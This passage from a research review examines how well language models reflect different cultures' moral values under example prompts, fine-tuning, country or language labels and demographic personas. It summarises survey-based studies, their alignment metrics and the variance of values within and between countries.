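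Compared with the survey answers, GPT-3 tended to understate the acceptability of divorce and homosexuality in rich Western countries. For countries outside the rich West, it tended to overstate the acceptability of political violence, suicide and a man beating his wife. Ramezani and Xu could not tell whether the training text lacked these countries' norms or mostly described them from outside. A foreign journalist's report on violence in a country, for example, may well be accurate but is a poor guide to what people there approve of.

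Newer models have a much better picture of countries as they are now. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with survey results for 40 countries. The models placed countries well relative to one another but were unreliable about how values had changed over time. A young couple in a fast-changing country might therefore give accurate examples of what their friends think and still get advice their parents' generation would have given.

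A very long prompt can avoid some of this by describing the culture in detail, so that the model learns about the culture from the prompt instead of recognising it. But someone then has to collect hundreds of judgements, which is most of the work that the proposal was meant to avoid by using a few cues.

### Survey answers as examples

In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) ran the most direct test of a cultural prompt made of examples. They used 237 statements from the World Values Survey, each with a gap and two possible words to fill it, such as "Religion is _ to me" with "important" or "unimportant". They asked a model to complete each statement ten times without examples. If any of the ten answers went against the majority in the target country, they counted the statement as misaligned and tried it again after five other statements filled in with that country's majority answers.

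They tried four ways of choosing the five statements:

- at random from the whole survey
- at random from the same survey category as the test statement
- by similar wording, within the same category
- by similar wording, across the whole survey

The last of these worked best. With American answers in English, Llama 3 8B got closer to the majority on 73% of its 117 misaligned statements, stayed the same on 9% and moved further away on 18%. When an answer improved, the error usually fell by 80% to 100%. Shuffling the five examples didn't change the 73% figure, which suggests their order mattered little.

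Examples chosen at random worked less well than examples worded like the new question, which counts against the idea that the model was identifying a country. Five answers on a wide range of subjects should reveal a country at least as well as answers to five nearly identical questions, since similar questions mostly repeat the same evidence. The advantage of similar wording suggests that the model was partly reusing the answers to similar questions, which it could do without any idea of the country. For the job abroad, the most similar example in the prompt would then have more influence than the culture the examples describe together.

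Choenni and Shutova ran the best method on five models from 2024 or earlier. In English, it improved 73% of misaligned statements for Llama 3, 70% for Mistral 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 65% for Command R and 51% for BLOOMz. Command R had the smallest share of answers that got worse, at 8%.

They also tested 13 other languages, pairing each with one country and using only the languages that a model supported. The table gives the share of misaligned statements that improved, then the share that got worse, for three of the models:

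| Language and country | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Command R | BLOOMz |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 70% / 14% | 65% / 8% | 51% / 31% |
| German, Germany | 72% / 13% | 68% / 5% | 60% / 31% |
| Greek, Greece | 62% / 18% | 65% / 6% | 69% / 24% |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | 65% / 16% | 72% / 6% | 59% / 32% |
| Turkish, Turkey | 57% / 23% | 62% / 5% | 68% / 24% |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | 58% / 17% | 59% / 11% | 51% / 39% |
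| Bengali, Bangladesh | 53% / 24% | Not tested | 53% / 36% |

The method helped more often than it hurt in every country, and it didn't consistently favour the United States. Gemini's results were worst for Bangladesh, where nearly one answer got worse for every two that improved. BLOOMz, whose training text was only about 30% English, did better in most other languages than in English. The subjects on which the examples helped also varied by country. With BLOOMz, the examples corrected unusually many Turkish answers about religion. They also corrected many answers about political interest in Romanian and Vietnamese, but few in English.

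These percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they exclude statements that a model had already completed correctly ten times out of ten, which could only have got worse. A statement with one wrong answer in ten may also improve on a second attempt by luck. The corrections were too large for luck to explain most of the result, but the effect on all 237 statements must be smaller than 73% suggests. The study also compared five examples with none, rather than with five from a different country, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement depended on having the right country's answers.

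When asked to explain their answers, models usually cited the content of the examples. In one case, the examples expressed confidence in the courts and the police but none in the press, the banks or parliament. Llama 3 then answered that the speaker had no confidence in the government, explaining that the speaker seemed to trust the courts and police but not institutions like parliament. Occasionally, though, a model's stated reason for agreeing was that the previous answers had agreed. A model that follows this pattern would agree with anything after five agreements. The models' explanations also may not show how they reached their answers.

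Choenni and Shutova say their method can work only if the model already associates the values that tend to go together in a culture. They also note that real users seldom fill in survey statements. Someone with a job offer and a frail parent, for example, would describe their situation, and the experiment doesn't show that adding five survey answers would change the advice they get.

### Recent tests with examples

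Recent work on the strongest models mostly prompts them with a culture's name and no examples of its values, as *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) did with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The more recent tests that include examples use smaller models.

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, tested three small models that reason before they answer, each of which had learned to do so from the larger DeepSeek-R1. For each of 18 countries, they set aside five World Values Survey questions on each of 13 topics as a source of examples, and used the rest as the test. Every prompt told the model which country's culture it had. Some prompts also contained examples with the majority answers, and others contained cultural norms that the model itself had derived from the examples. The scores run up to 100, for a perfect match with a country's majority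 answers:

| Model | Country only | Country and examples | Country and derived norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 61.22 | 60.38 | 61.66 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 64.13 | 62.05 | 65.80 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 65.55 | 67.21 | 68.24 |

Raw examples made the two smaller models perform worse. The country's name had already identified the culture, so the examples could only add detail about it. That detail may have distracted the smaller models, while the largest could use it.

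Norms worked better than raw examples in all three models. This is encouraging for the abstraction step, and it contrasts with the informal attempt to summarise the values of "John" for GPT-4, which didn't work well. The two are not quite comparable, because Wang and colleagues kept a norm for each question alongside the general summary, so the prompt preserved the particular judgements. Some of the benefit came from information already in the model. In the 14-billion-parameter model, norms generated from the country and topic, without using any survey answers, raised the score to 66.40.

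The norms were less useful when the team listed all the answers to each survey question, from most to least common, than when they gave only the top answer. But the score counts only the top answer, so a model got no credit for learning how much people in a country disagree.

The training that turns a model into a helpful assistant may make its answers harder to change with examples. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks where the right answer depends on who is answering. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven. It seldom hurt performance on ordinary tests of ability. One explanation they suggest is that instruction tuning gives a model very strong priors, which a few examples can't overcome.

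In one of these tasks, a model saw up to 21 of a person's World Values Survey answers and predicted the next one. Gemma 3 12B was right 42.1% of the time before instruction tuning and 40.4% after. Its confidence changed more. The base version typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 22%, while the instruction-tuned version typically gave it about 2%, because it put nearly all the probability on one answer, which was usually wrong.

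Sorensen and colleagues then trained base models on many tasks of this kind to make them better at adjusting to the examples they are given. On survey answers from people not included in the training data, the trained versions of Gemma and Qwen3 14B reached 42.6% and 44.3% accuracy, compared with 41.1% for the base model. These gains are small, but the probabilities became much more realistic, which a model needs if it has to average over several possible cultures.

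### Training on values instead

A developer can also train the model on the examples. The effect is then permanent, and users don't need to supply anything. But the values apply to everyone who uses the model, whatever their culture.

In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI showed that adapting a language model to chosen values can take little data. For *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, they wrote down positions on eight sensitive topics, such as violence, health and relationships. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with those positions. Seventy were on broad subjects like history and technology, and ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", were on topics where the model had done badly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on these answers.

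Human raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer found that the new models' answers fitted the positions significantly better on every topic. The answers were also less toxic. Part of the improvement could have come from training on good writing, so Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Those copies improved much less. The 80 answers had the greatest effect on the largest model, and most of its scores on tests of general ability stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

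Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set, so the models had generalized beyond its 80 replies. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that GPT-3 drew on similar text from its original training. If so, fine-tuning raised the prior in the formula for an outlook that the model had already learned, and a small dataset has the same weakness as a short prompt. Eighty answers from a community missing from the original training text would probably achieve much less.

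The project also shows how much a value dataset depends on its writers. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that they chose the positions from an American point of view and worked only in English. Their position on relationships is that standards are subjective and depend on culture and personal needs. A model with this outlook might tell the person with the job offer that there is no single right way to treat a parent, which would itself be controversial in many families.

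Ramezani and Xu used real survey answers from many countries instead. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on sentences of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]", then compared its moral scores with national averages it had not seen. The table gives the correlations for the World Values Survey, along with those for the English speakers' ratings, on which the model had originally scored 0.80:

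| Held out from training | Countries' ratings, before | Countries' ratings, after | English speakers' ratings, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of country and topic | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The model's predictions correlated highly with the morals of countries that were not in its training data. However, a model that learned only the worldwide average for each topic could also get a high correlation, because people nearly everywhere condemn violence against others more than divorce. On topics that the model had not trained on, which are a harder test, the correlation was much lower. Predictions also remained better for Western countries than for others.

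But the match with the English speakers got worse. It dropped further, to between 0.61 and 0.67, for a similar set of models trained on surveys by the Pew Research Center. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a larger model may have room for both sets of norms. A cultural prompt avoids this problem because it affects only one conversation.

*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a different problem: models can move closer to World Values Survey answers at the expense of diversity, giving answers that vary less than those of real people. In the case of the frail parent, a flattened model of Germany might consistently answer that children have a duty of care, and leave out the 36% of Germans who disagreed in the survey.

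## Prompting with a country, a language or a demographic profile

Few people will collect their neighbours' judgements before asking a language model for advice. It is much easier to write "I'm from Egypt", ask in Arabic, or mention being a 34-year-old nurse from Cairo. These details indicate a group, but not what its members value.

### What a label can do

Examples help a model identify a culture and also give it information about that culture. A few judgements can show a model that people in a certain village admire emigrants who send money home, even if the village wasn't in its training text. A label such as "Egypt" can replace dozens of examples to identify the culture, but it adds no information about Egyptians, so it doesn't change what the model predicts they would say.

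A label therefore works best, and may be enough, for a culture that the model has learned a lot about but doesn't draw on by default. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models tended to give English-centric answers even when writing in other languages, but that their answers became significantly more local when the prompt stated the cultural context.

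Labels also differ in how broad a group they cover. "Egypt" covers both a surgeon in Cairo and a farmer in the south, and "Spanish" covers speakers in both Madrid and Mexico City. A detailed profile is narrower, but the model's training data probably contains much less about 34-year-old nurses in Cairo than about Egypt.

### Models' default values

A model given no cultural label still has to answer from some point of view. In 2021, researchers with early access to GPT-3 asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the summaries changed the values in the originals. They presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism as dating advice, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case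 for controlling immigration. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better.

More than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English, and Johnson and colleagues attribute the changes to its largely American sources. They suggest that GPT-3 did not change the UN texts in this way because committees had already written them to suit many countries. Another possible explanation is that the training data included many UN documents. The study is exploratory, as the researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves. That version of GPT-3 no longer exists, but the study is still historically useful because OpenAI had done little by then to adjust the model's values.

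Later models still favour some countries' values by default. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective. The questions came from the World Values Survey and from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The prompts shifted the answers towards the chosen country but did not remove a bias towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Models from different parts of the world shared this bias, and gave fairly neutral answers on most subjects.

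Models' default values may be individualist. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports a strong overall bias toward individualism in models' answers to dilemmas. However, it used only ten dilemmas, and the answers were scored by two other language models, which may have had the same bias.

*CCD-Bench* (2025) found more mixed results when it had 17 models choose between answers that reflected the values of different regions and explain their choices. No model chose the Eastern European answer more than 8.2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it only 2.7% of the time. But the models' explanations were not especially individualist, and often mentioned group solidarity, long-term thinking and getting things done. GPT-4.1 mentioned loyalty to a family or team in 54.7% of its explanations, while no model mentioned assertiveness in more than 11%. A model could therefore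 mention family loyalty when discussing the frail parent and still recommend what a Dutch adviser would.

### Measuring the distance from a country's answers

To find out whether a label works, researchers have to compare a model's answers with a population's. The earth mover's distance measures the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other, where movement is the share of answers that move multiplied by the number of steps they move along the scale. Counting exact matches is too crude because it ignores that "disagree" is closer to "disagree strongly" than "agree" is.

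Suppose that 40% of people agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 40% disagree, while a model always agrees. To match the people, 20% of the model's answers must move one step and 40% must move two, so the distance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, turn the distance between a model's answers p and a population's answers q into a score from 0 to 1:

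alignment = 1 − EMD(p, q) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible answers. With three answers and a distance of 1, the model scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

A model that always gave the neutral answer would do better. Its distance would be only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it would score 0.6, although just a fifth of the people are neutral. The measure favors neutral answers when people disagree, which is a problem if models already tend to give them.

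Scores can also be high when the answers match poorly. On the survey question of whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, a model that gave exactly the Egyptian answers would score 0.59 for Germany, and one that always said "neither" would score 0.74. These scores exclude people who didn't answer. The change in a score when the prompt names a country is therefore more informative than the score itself.

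### Naming a country

Shen and colleagues measured this change with 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, and gave them personas from the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic, China, Mexico and Egypt. They read each model's answer in three ways: from the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the option's full text, and the text the model produced in ten attempts.

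Naming the country brought the models' answers closer to that country's in every case except the text written by the small Llama 3.2 3B. The probabilities usually moved further than the text did, and much further in some models, including Llama 3.1 70B. This matters because someone asking about a job abroad sees only the text.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares three ways to mention a country in a prompt: saying that the user comes from there, asking the model to play someone from there, or asking how people there would answer. The study covers 101 survey questions and 13 pairings of a language with a country, with 21,008 answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The choice of framing had a large effect on the answers. Mentioning the country often changed them substantially, but did not always bring them closer to those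 of people who live there.

Some of this difference is reasonable. A woman who says she is from Egypt hasn't asked what Egyptians would do, and she may be asking a language model because she already knows what her relatives would say. She should ask for a prediction of her community's view if she wants one.

A label can also fail almost completely. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) tested models with Hofstede's questionnaire in English and Chinese, with an American label, a Chinese label or none. GPT-5 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, gave answers close to those of Americans. None of the three came close to the answers of Chinese people, even with a Chinese label or when tested in Chinese. Each condition had only 20 completed surveys, the minimum that Hofstede's manual allows for a population, and 20 runs of one model are not much like 20 people. Still, the result counts against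 the idea that a model built in China will express Chinese values when prompted.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* also tested whether models distinguish correctly between countries. The models' scores for ten countries had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.42 with the benchmark. With so few countries, this could easily be due to chance, and Japan's result went in the opposite direction from expected. Recent models did better on survey questions in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. A country label probably works tolerably for ranking countries on familiar survey subjects, and less well for dilemmas.

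### Changing the language

Someone who asks in Arabic may expect an answer that suits Arabic speakers. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* describes two ways a multilingual model could behave. It could be like a polyglot, who holds the same opinions in every language, or like a multitude of people who each speak one language and have their own values. Language can serve as a cultural prompt only if the model behaves like a multitude. Testing this requires good translations, so the study uses survey questions that people, rather than machines, translated into eight European languages.

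*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) tested older models on Hofstede's questionnaire. A model expressed similar values when the researchers varied the prompt within one language, but notably different values when they changed the language. The study also found that differences in values between models were related to differences in how well they generated text. If the same is true across languages, a model may seem to have different values in Hindi partly because its Hindi is poor.

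Prompting in a language helps only if it makes the answers more like those of the language's speakers. In *One Model, Many Morals*, 13 open models judged dilemmas from UniMoral, a dataset with judgements from native speakers of six languages. The models matched English speakers best, with an F1 score of 0.75. They scored 0.63 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.57 for Russian, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi.

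Translation can't explain these gaps, since each language had its own original judgements. On a separate dataset of Chinese judgements, the models did best when they read the dilemmas in Russian. Changing the language affected the verdicts more than it affected the moral ideas behind them. In *One Model, Many Morals*, the explanations from the most accurate model, Qwen3.5 27B, were mainly utilitarian in every language except Hindi, where they put duties first.

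#### The language of the question and of the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can reason in a language other than the user's. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the two languages independently. It used 847 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where users judge whether someone was in the wrong, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese dataset. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judged each dilemma in both English and Chinese, with instructions to reason in one language or the other, for four conditions in total.

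The main measure was how often a model blamed the person telling the story. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning moved this rate by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the language of the dilemma moved it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3 points. Verdicts that change in opposite directions can cancel out in these figures. Claude's overall rate moved by less than three points in either test, but up to 19% of its individual verdicts changed.

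Models generally judged people more leniently when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese. However, the relative importance of moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between conditions. If the models had adopted Chinese values, that ranking should have changed too. Li and colleagues compare the leniency to a known effect in bilingual people, who often judge differently in a foreign language.

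This result may have other explanations. The reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long, so the models may have been lenient because they considered less. Some models also kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. Among those that mostly followed instructions, the reasoning language had 1.6 times as much effect on the Chinese dilemmas as the dilemma's language, rather than twice as much.

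Someone with a frail parent may therefore never see the language that has the larger effect. They choose the language of their question, but often not the language in which the model reasons.

#### Reasoning in the user's language

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, tried to make models reason well in the user's language. They first built a benchmark called MCLASH by adapting 345 English dilemmas for speakers of Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. A model rewrote details that didn't fit, so that Amazon might become the Korean company Naver, and native speakers corrected the results. The benchmark has 1,852 situations and 9,260 descriptions of characters. For each character, a model must judge whether an act is acceptable from that person's point of view, and can answer "ambiguous".

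In the MET method, the model first picks the most relevant of 37 "grounds", which include moral theories, value systems and ways of handling conflict. It then reasons from them in the user's language. The models often picked several grounds but ignored most of them, so Lee and colleagues added a training stage and called the result MET-D. They generated new dilemmas in which a character's priorities determine the right answer, then trained the model on its own reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that reached that answer.

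The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on MCLASH. In each cell, the first score is the average for English, Chinese and Spanish, and the second is the average for Korean, Hindi and Malay:

| Model | Original | MET | MET-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 64.2 / 53.4 | 64.6 / 52.9 | 67.7 / 57.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.6 / 52.8 | 69.8 / 52.8 | 71.8 / 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 / 55.2 | 61.8 / 52.4 | 69.1 / 60.4 |

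Prompting alone hardly helped the Qwen models and made Gemma worse. With training, scores rose by an average of 3.7 points over the original models, with the largest gain, 12.9 points, for Malay with Qwen3 8B. That model's average gain across the three weaker languages (Malay, Korean and Hindi) was only 3.5 points, so its Korean and Hindi scores must together have fallen by about 2.5 points. On average, the three weaker languages remained well behind the other three in every model, though Qwen3 4B with MET-D did better in Malay (65.5) than in Chinese (62.3).

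Before training, Qwen3 4B rarely reasoned in Korean, Hindi, Malay or Spanish unless forced to, and forcing it lowered its average score by 2.2 points. After training, it mostly used the user's language without being forced and scored slightly higher than the original model. A user who reads only Malay can then check the reasoning, which is useful even if the verdict stays the same.

The grounds that helped most differed by language. Relationship-based authority helped most in Spanish, and contractarianism, which derives moral rules from agreement, helped in Korean and Chinese. Lee and colleagues connect the Spanish result to Latin American family values and the Korean and Chinese results to Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. The link to Confucianism seems loose, since contractarianism is a largely Western theory and one could find a similar cultural explanation for almost any result.

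MCLASH also tests whether a model can apply the values that the prompt says a character holds, which is narrower than testing its knowledge of a culture. If a Korean daughter says that she puts her father's care before her career, MET-D should help the model accept that priority, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model knows what her neighbours would think.

### Adding a demographic profile

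A profile adds details such as age, sex, religion and occupation to the name of a culture. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test, and compares models with people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Its dataset, Re3Culture, covers 924 people. The team recruited people with a long connection to each culture and sought a spread of ages, sexes, regions and ethnic groups, but didn't try to match the national population exactly.

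Participants filled in Hofstede's questionnaire and a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. They also wrote principles for subjects such as family and work, and answered open questions that they considered realistic, important and distinctive in their culture. For each open question, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote an answer and listed inappropriate responses. They did this once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expected. In total, they produced 21,631 principles and 6,402 sets of answers to open questions.

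Yao and colleagues asked people to rank values because a preferred answer doesn't show what someone values. In an existing dataset of conversations about values and controversies, 55.7% of people's explanations for preferring a reply cited helpfulness, while only 11.4% cited agreement with their values.

#### Three kinds of prompt

The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, several models developed for Japan, Korea or Southeast Asia, and 22 versions of Qwen3.5 27B fine-tuned for particular countries. They answered under three conditions:

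- **Direct:** the model uses its default judgement, without adopting a culture or persona.
- **Cultural:** the model answers from values widely shared in the target culture today, and avoids stereotypes.
- **Demographic:** the model plays one person from the culture, using the anonymous profile of a real participant.

For Schwartz's values, the researchers first subtracted each person's average score from their score for each value, so that people who agree with everything don't seem to have stronger values. They then calculated the mean absolute distance, which is the average gap between two groups' scores across the ten values. For example, if two groups differed by 0.4 on benevolence and 0.2 on power, their distance on those two values would be 0.3. They also compared how the groups ranked the values. For Hofstede's dimensions, they used only the mean absolute distance.

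Each open question came with its own list of up to 12 relevant values, drawn from a shared set of 396. The researchers compared people's priorities with the models' using a version of the earth mover's distance. The first-ranked value counted twice as much as the others, and moving weight between values added less to the distance if their meanings were similar. Replacing "supporting each other through hard times" with "fulfilling responsibility to care for dependents" should therefore add less than replacing it with "making your own major life choices".

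#### Results

On Schwartz's questionnaire, the models' direct answers matched all four cultures poorly. Cultural and demographic prompts brought the models closer, including the regional and fine-tuned models. But even a fairly small random subset of the real participants represented the whole group considerably better than any of the simulations did.

The simulated people were also too similar to one another. Changing the profile changed a model's answers less than the real groups differed. The differences between real groups are large. On Schwartz's values, the average distance was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. The simulations were generally closer to people aged 18 to 44 than to older people. In Singapore, they were closer to the Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians.

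In nearly every culture, the simulations were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they personally valued. People can be wrong about their neighbours, and Yao and colleagues note that beliefs about what a community expects may lag behind changes in personal values. A Korean son who asks a model for advice might therefore read that everyone would expect him to stay with his father, even though many of those people would privately tell him to go.

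The results were weaker on the open questions, which are closer to real requests for advice: neither cultural nor demographic prompts consistently brought the models' answers closer to those of the participants. A better match on a questionnaire evidently doesn't guarantee better answers about a particular situation.

The same is largely true of people. Participants' questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher in an open question only about 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Priorities also changed with the subject. Conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and justice, but far below it in questions about personal life choices. The job abroad could fall under either family or personal life choices, so including "values tradition" in a profile may not help much with it.

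Two features of the study make the effect of the prompts harder to judge. First, the analysis used English for the direct condition and the local language for the other two, except in Singapore, where everything was in English, so some of the improvement may come from the language rather than the label. Second, models playing people from various cultures generated most of the values that participants chose from, which could make the models look closer to people than they are. However, participants could add their own values, and the models still fell short.

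### Wording and irrelevant context

The parts of a prompt other than the label can also change the answer. In their study of survey questions, Shen and colleagues used three prompt styles that should have made no difference: a plain instruction, one that started the model's reply with "Certainly!", and one that included a worked example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the order of the options and replaced the letters with other symbols.

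The models often changed their answers, whichever way the researchers measured them. Answers were most stable when the researchers measured the probability of the whole written option, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Some of the problems were technical. For example, in a few models, including Bloomz, measuring the probability of "A" without a space before it instead of with one could change more than half of the answers.

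Researchers who ask each question in only one way could easily mistake such effects for cultural ones. Averaging over several wordings helps, but Shen and colleagues found that the order and labels of the options still mattered even then. They also point out that stability isn't enough. A method that always gave every option the same probability would be stable but uninformative.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, went further and added material that had nothing to do with values. They gave a version of ChatGPT from March 2023 the questionnaires on Schwartz's values and Hofstede's dimensions, in three experiments:

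1. The question came after a short conversation about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes.
2. The question appeared as a chat message, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX.
3. The question followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a type of music, such as jazz, gospel or heavy metal.

The researchers repeated each questionnaire 50 times with the answers in different orders. The topic of conversation and the format of the question each significantly affected all ten of Schwartz's values and all six of Hofstede's dimensions. The type of music affected nine of the values and four of the dimensions. For instance, ChatGPT scored higher on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar, and lower on benevolence when the question was written in C++ than as a chat.

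Kovač and colleagues conclude that a model should be treated as a mixture of perspectives, not as an individual with stable values. They say that any prompt selects one of these perspectives, whether or not the user intends it. This fits how a model learns. People who write C++ differ in many ways from people who write about gospel music, and a model that predicts text well will pick up on those differences.

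The result seems to conflict with *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, which found fairly steady values within each language. The two may be compatible, because a shift can be statistically clear but small compared with the difference between languages. But Kovač and colleagues say some of the changes they found were larger than those that years of development produce in people.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether a music genre or a programming language would still shift their answers. Larger models were steadier in Shen and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the effect may have shrunk, but those tests changed the format of the questions and did not add unrelated text. For now, it would be sensible to ask about the frail parent in a new conversation, not after a request to fix code.

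## Moral disagreement between and within cultures

Even if a model could predict exactly how opinion in every country divides on every moral question, and ignored everything irrelevant in its prompt, it could still be wrong about what one particular Egyptian thinks about caring for parents. Egyptians disagree with one another, so the model would need more information about that person to do better.

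### How much a country's name reveals

Statisticians measure how much answers differ by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Part of the variance comes from differences between countries' averages, and the rest from differences among people in the same country. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the between-country share:

ICC = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

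The ICC is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if countries differ but everyone within a country gives the same answer.

It also shows how much a country's name helps to predict one person's answer. Without the name, a model's best guess is the worldwide average, and its typical error is the standard deviation of everybody's answers (the square root of the variance). With the name, the best guess is the country's average, and only the differences within the country remain as error. This gives

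typical error with the country / typical error without it = √(1 − ICC)

If country accounts for 15% of the variance in answers to a question, knowing a person's country cuts the typical error in predicting their answer by only about 8%, because √0.85 is about 0.92.

That 15% is a realistic figure. In *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025), Palikot, Haas and Kryś calculated the ICC for 243 questions in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. The table gives their averages for six subjects, with the cut in error that each one implies:

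| Subject | Between-country share | Cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 17% |
| Religion | 26% | 14% |
| Corruption | 17% | 9% |
| Migration | 17% | 9% |
| Economy | 13% | 7% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 5% |

On every question, answers varied more within countries than between them. Even for religion, about three quarters of the variation was within countries. The importance people gave to family hardly varied between countries, but nearly everyone calls family important, and saying so doesn't commit anyone to a view about emigrating.

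These shares depend on which countries take part. When Palikot and colleagues added data from the European Values Study, which greatly increased the number of Western countries, the new pattern across questions had a correlation of only 0.60 with the original.

Two countries must be far apart for the country's name to help much in predicting a person's answer, as the survey question about caring for parents shows. If "disagree strongly" scores 1 and "agree strongly" scores 5, the average is 3.1 in Germany and 4.8 in Egypt. With equal weight for each country, this gap accounts for about 46% of the variance in answers, and knowing the country cuts the typical prediction error by about 26%. Germany and Egypt are unusually far apart, so country probably accounts for much less of the variance across all countries.

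Naming the country in a prompt also helps much more for Egypt than for Germany. A typical Egyptian's answer is about half a point from the Egyptian average, so the country's name is nearly enough to predict it, while a typical German's answer is 1.2 points from the German average.

A low ICC doesn't mean that countries are alike. On a question with an ICC of 15%, one country's average might be one standard deviation of country averages above that of a typical country, and another's one below. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher country will score above a random person from the lower one about 72% of the time. Country is therefore a weak guide to any one person's answer. But someone who leaves a frail parent faces the opinion of a whole village, and the village's average can matter a great deal to them even if it predicts individuals badly.

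### Predicting one person's values

If 60% of a country would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no, a model given only a person's country can do no better than predict yes, which is wrong for 40% of people. If it varied its answers to match the population, saying yes 60% of the time, it would be right about a random person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that gives a single answer therefore has to lose either accuracy about individuals or a realistic picture of their disagreement. Reporting the split avoids this, and is also more useful to someone who wants to know how the neighbours will react.

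More information about the person should help. Jiang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could predict a person's survey answers from their other answers, using IndieValueCatalog, a dataset that covers 93,279 people. Given 200 answers, leading models of 2024 were right about 55% to 65% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 45%.

Giving GPT-4o a person's demographic profile, such as their age, income and whether they are an immigrant, raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 60.3%, about as much as giving it 50 of the person's other answers. When the model already had the person's answers, adding the profile made no significant difference.

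GPT-4o did worse than the worldwide majority answer (65.0%), so its results understate what can be learned from this information. Jiang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the profiles and answers of other respondents:

| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| 200 other answers | 63.5% | 73.7% |

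After training, a model given a person's profile was three percentage points more accurate than the worldwide majority answer, while a model given the person's other answers was nearly nine points more accurate. This favours cultural prompts made of judgements over those made of labels, though 200 answers are far more than "a few". The best trained version was right 74.7% of the time. Some of its errors are probably unavoidable, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

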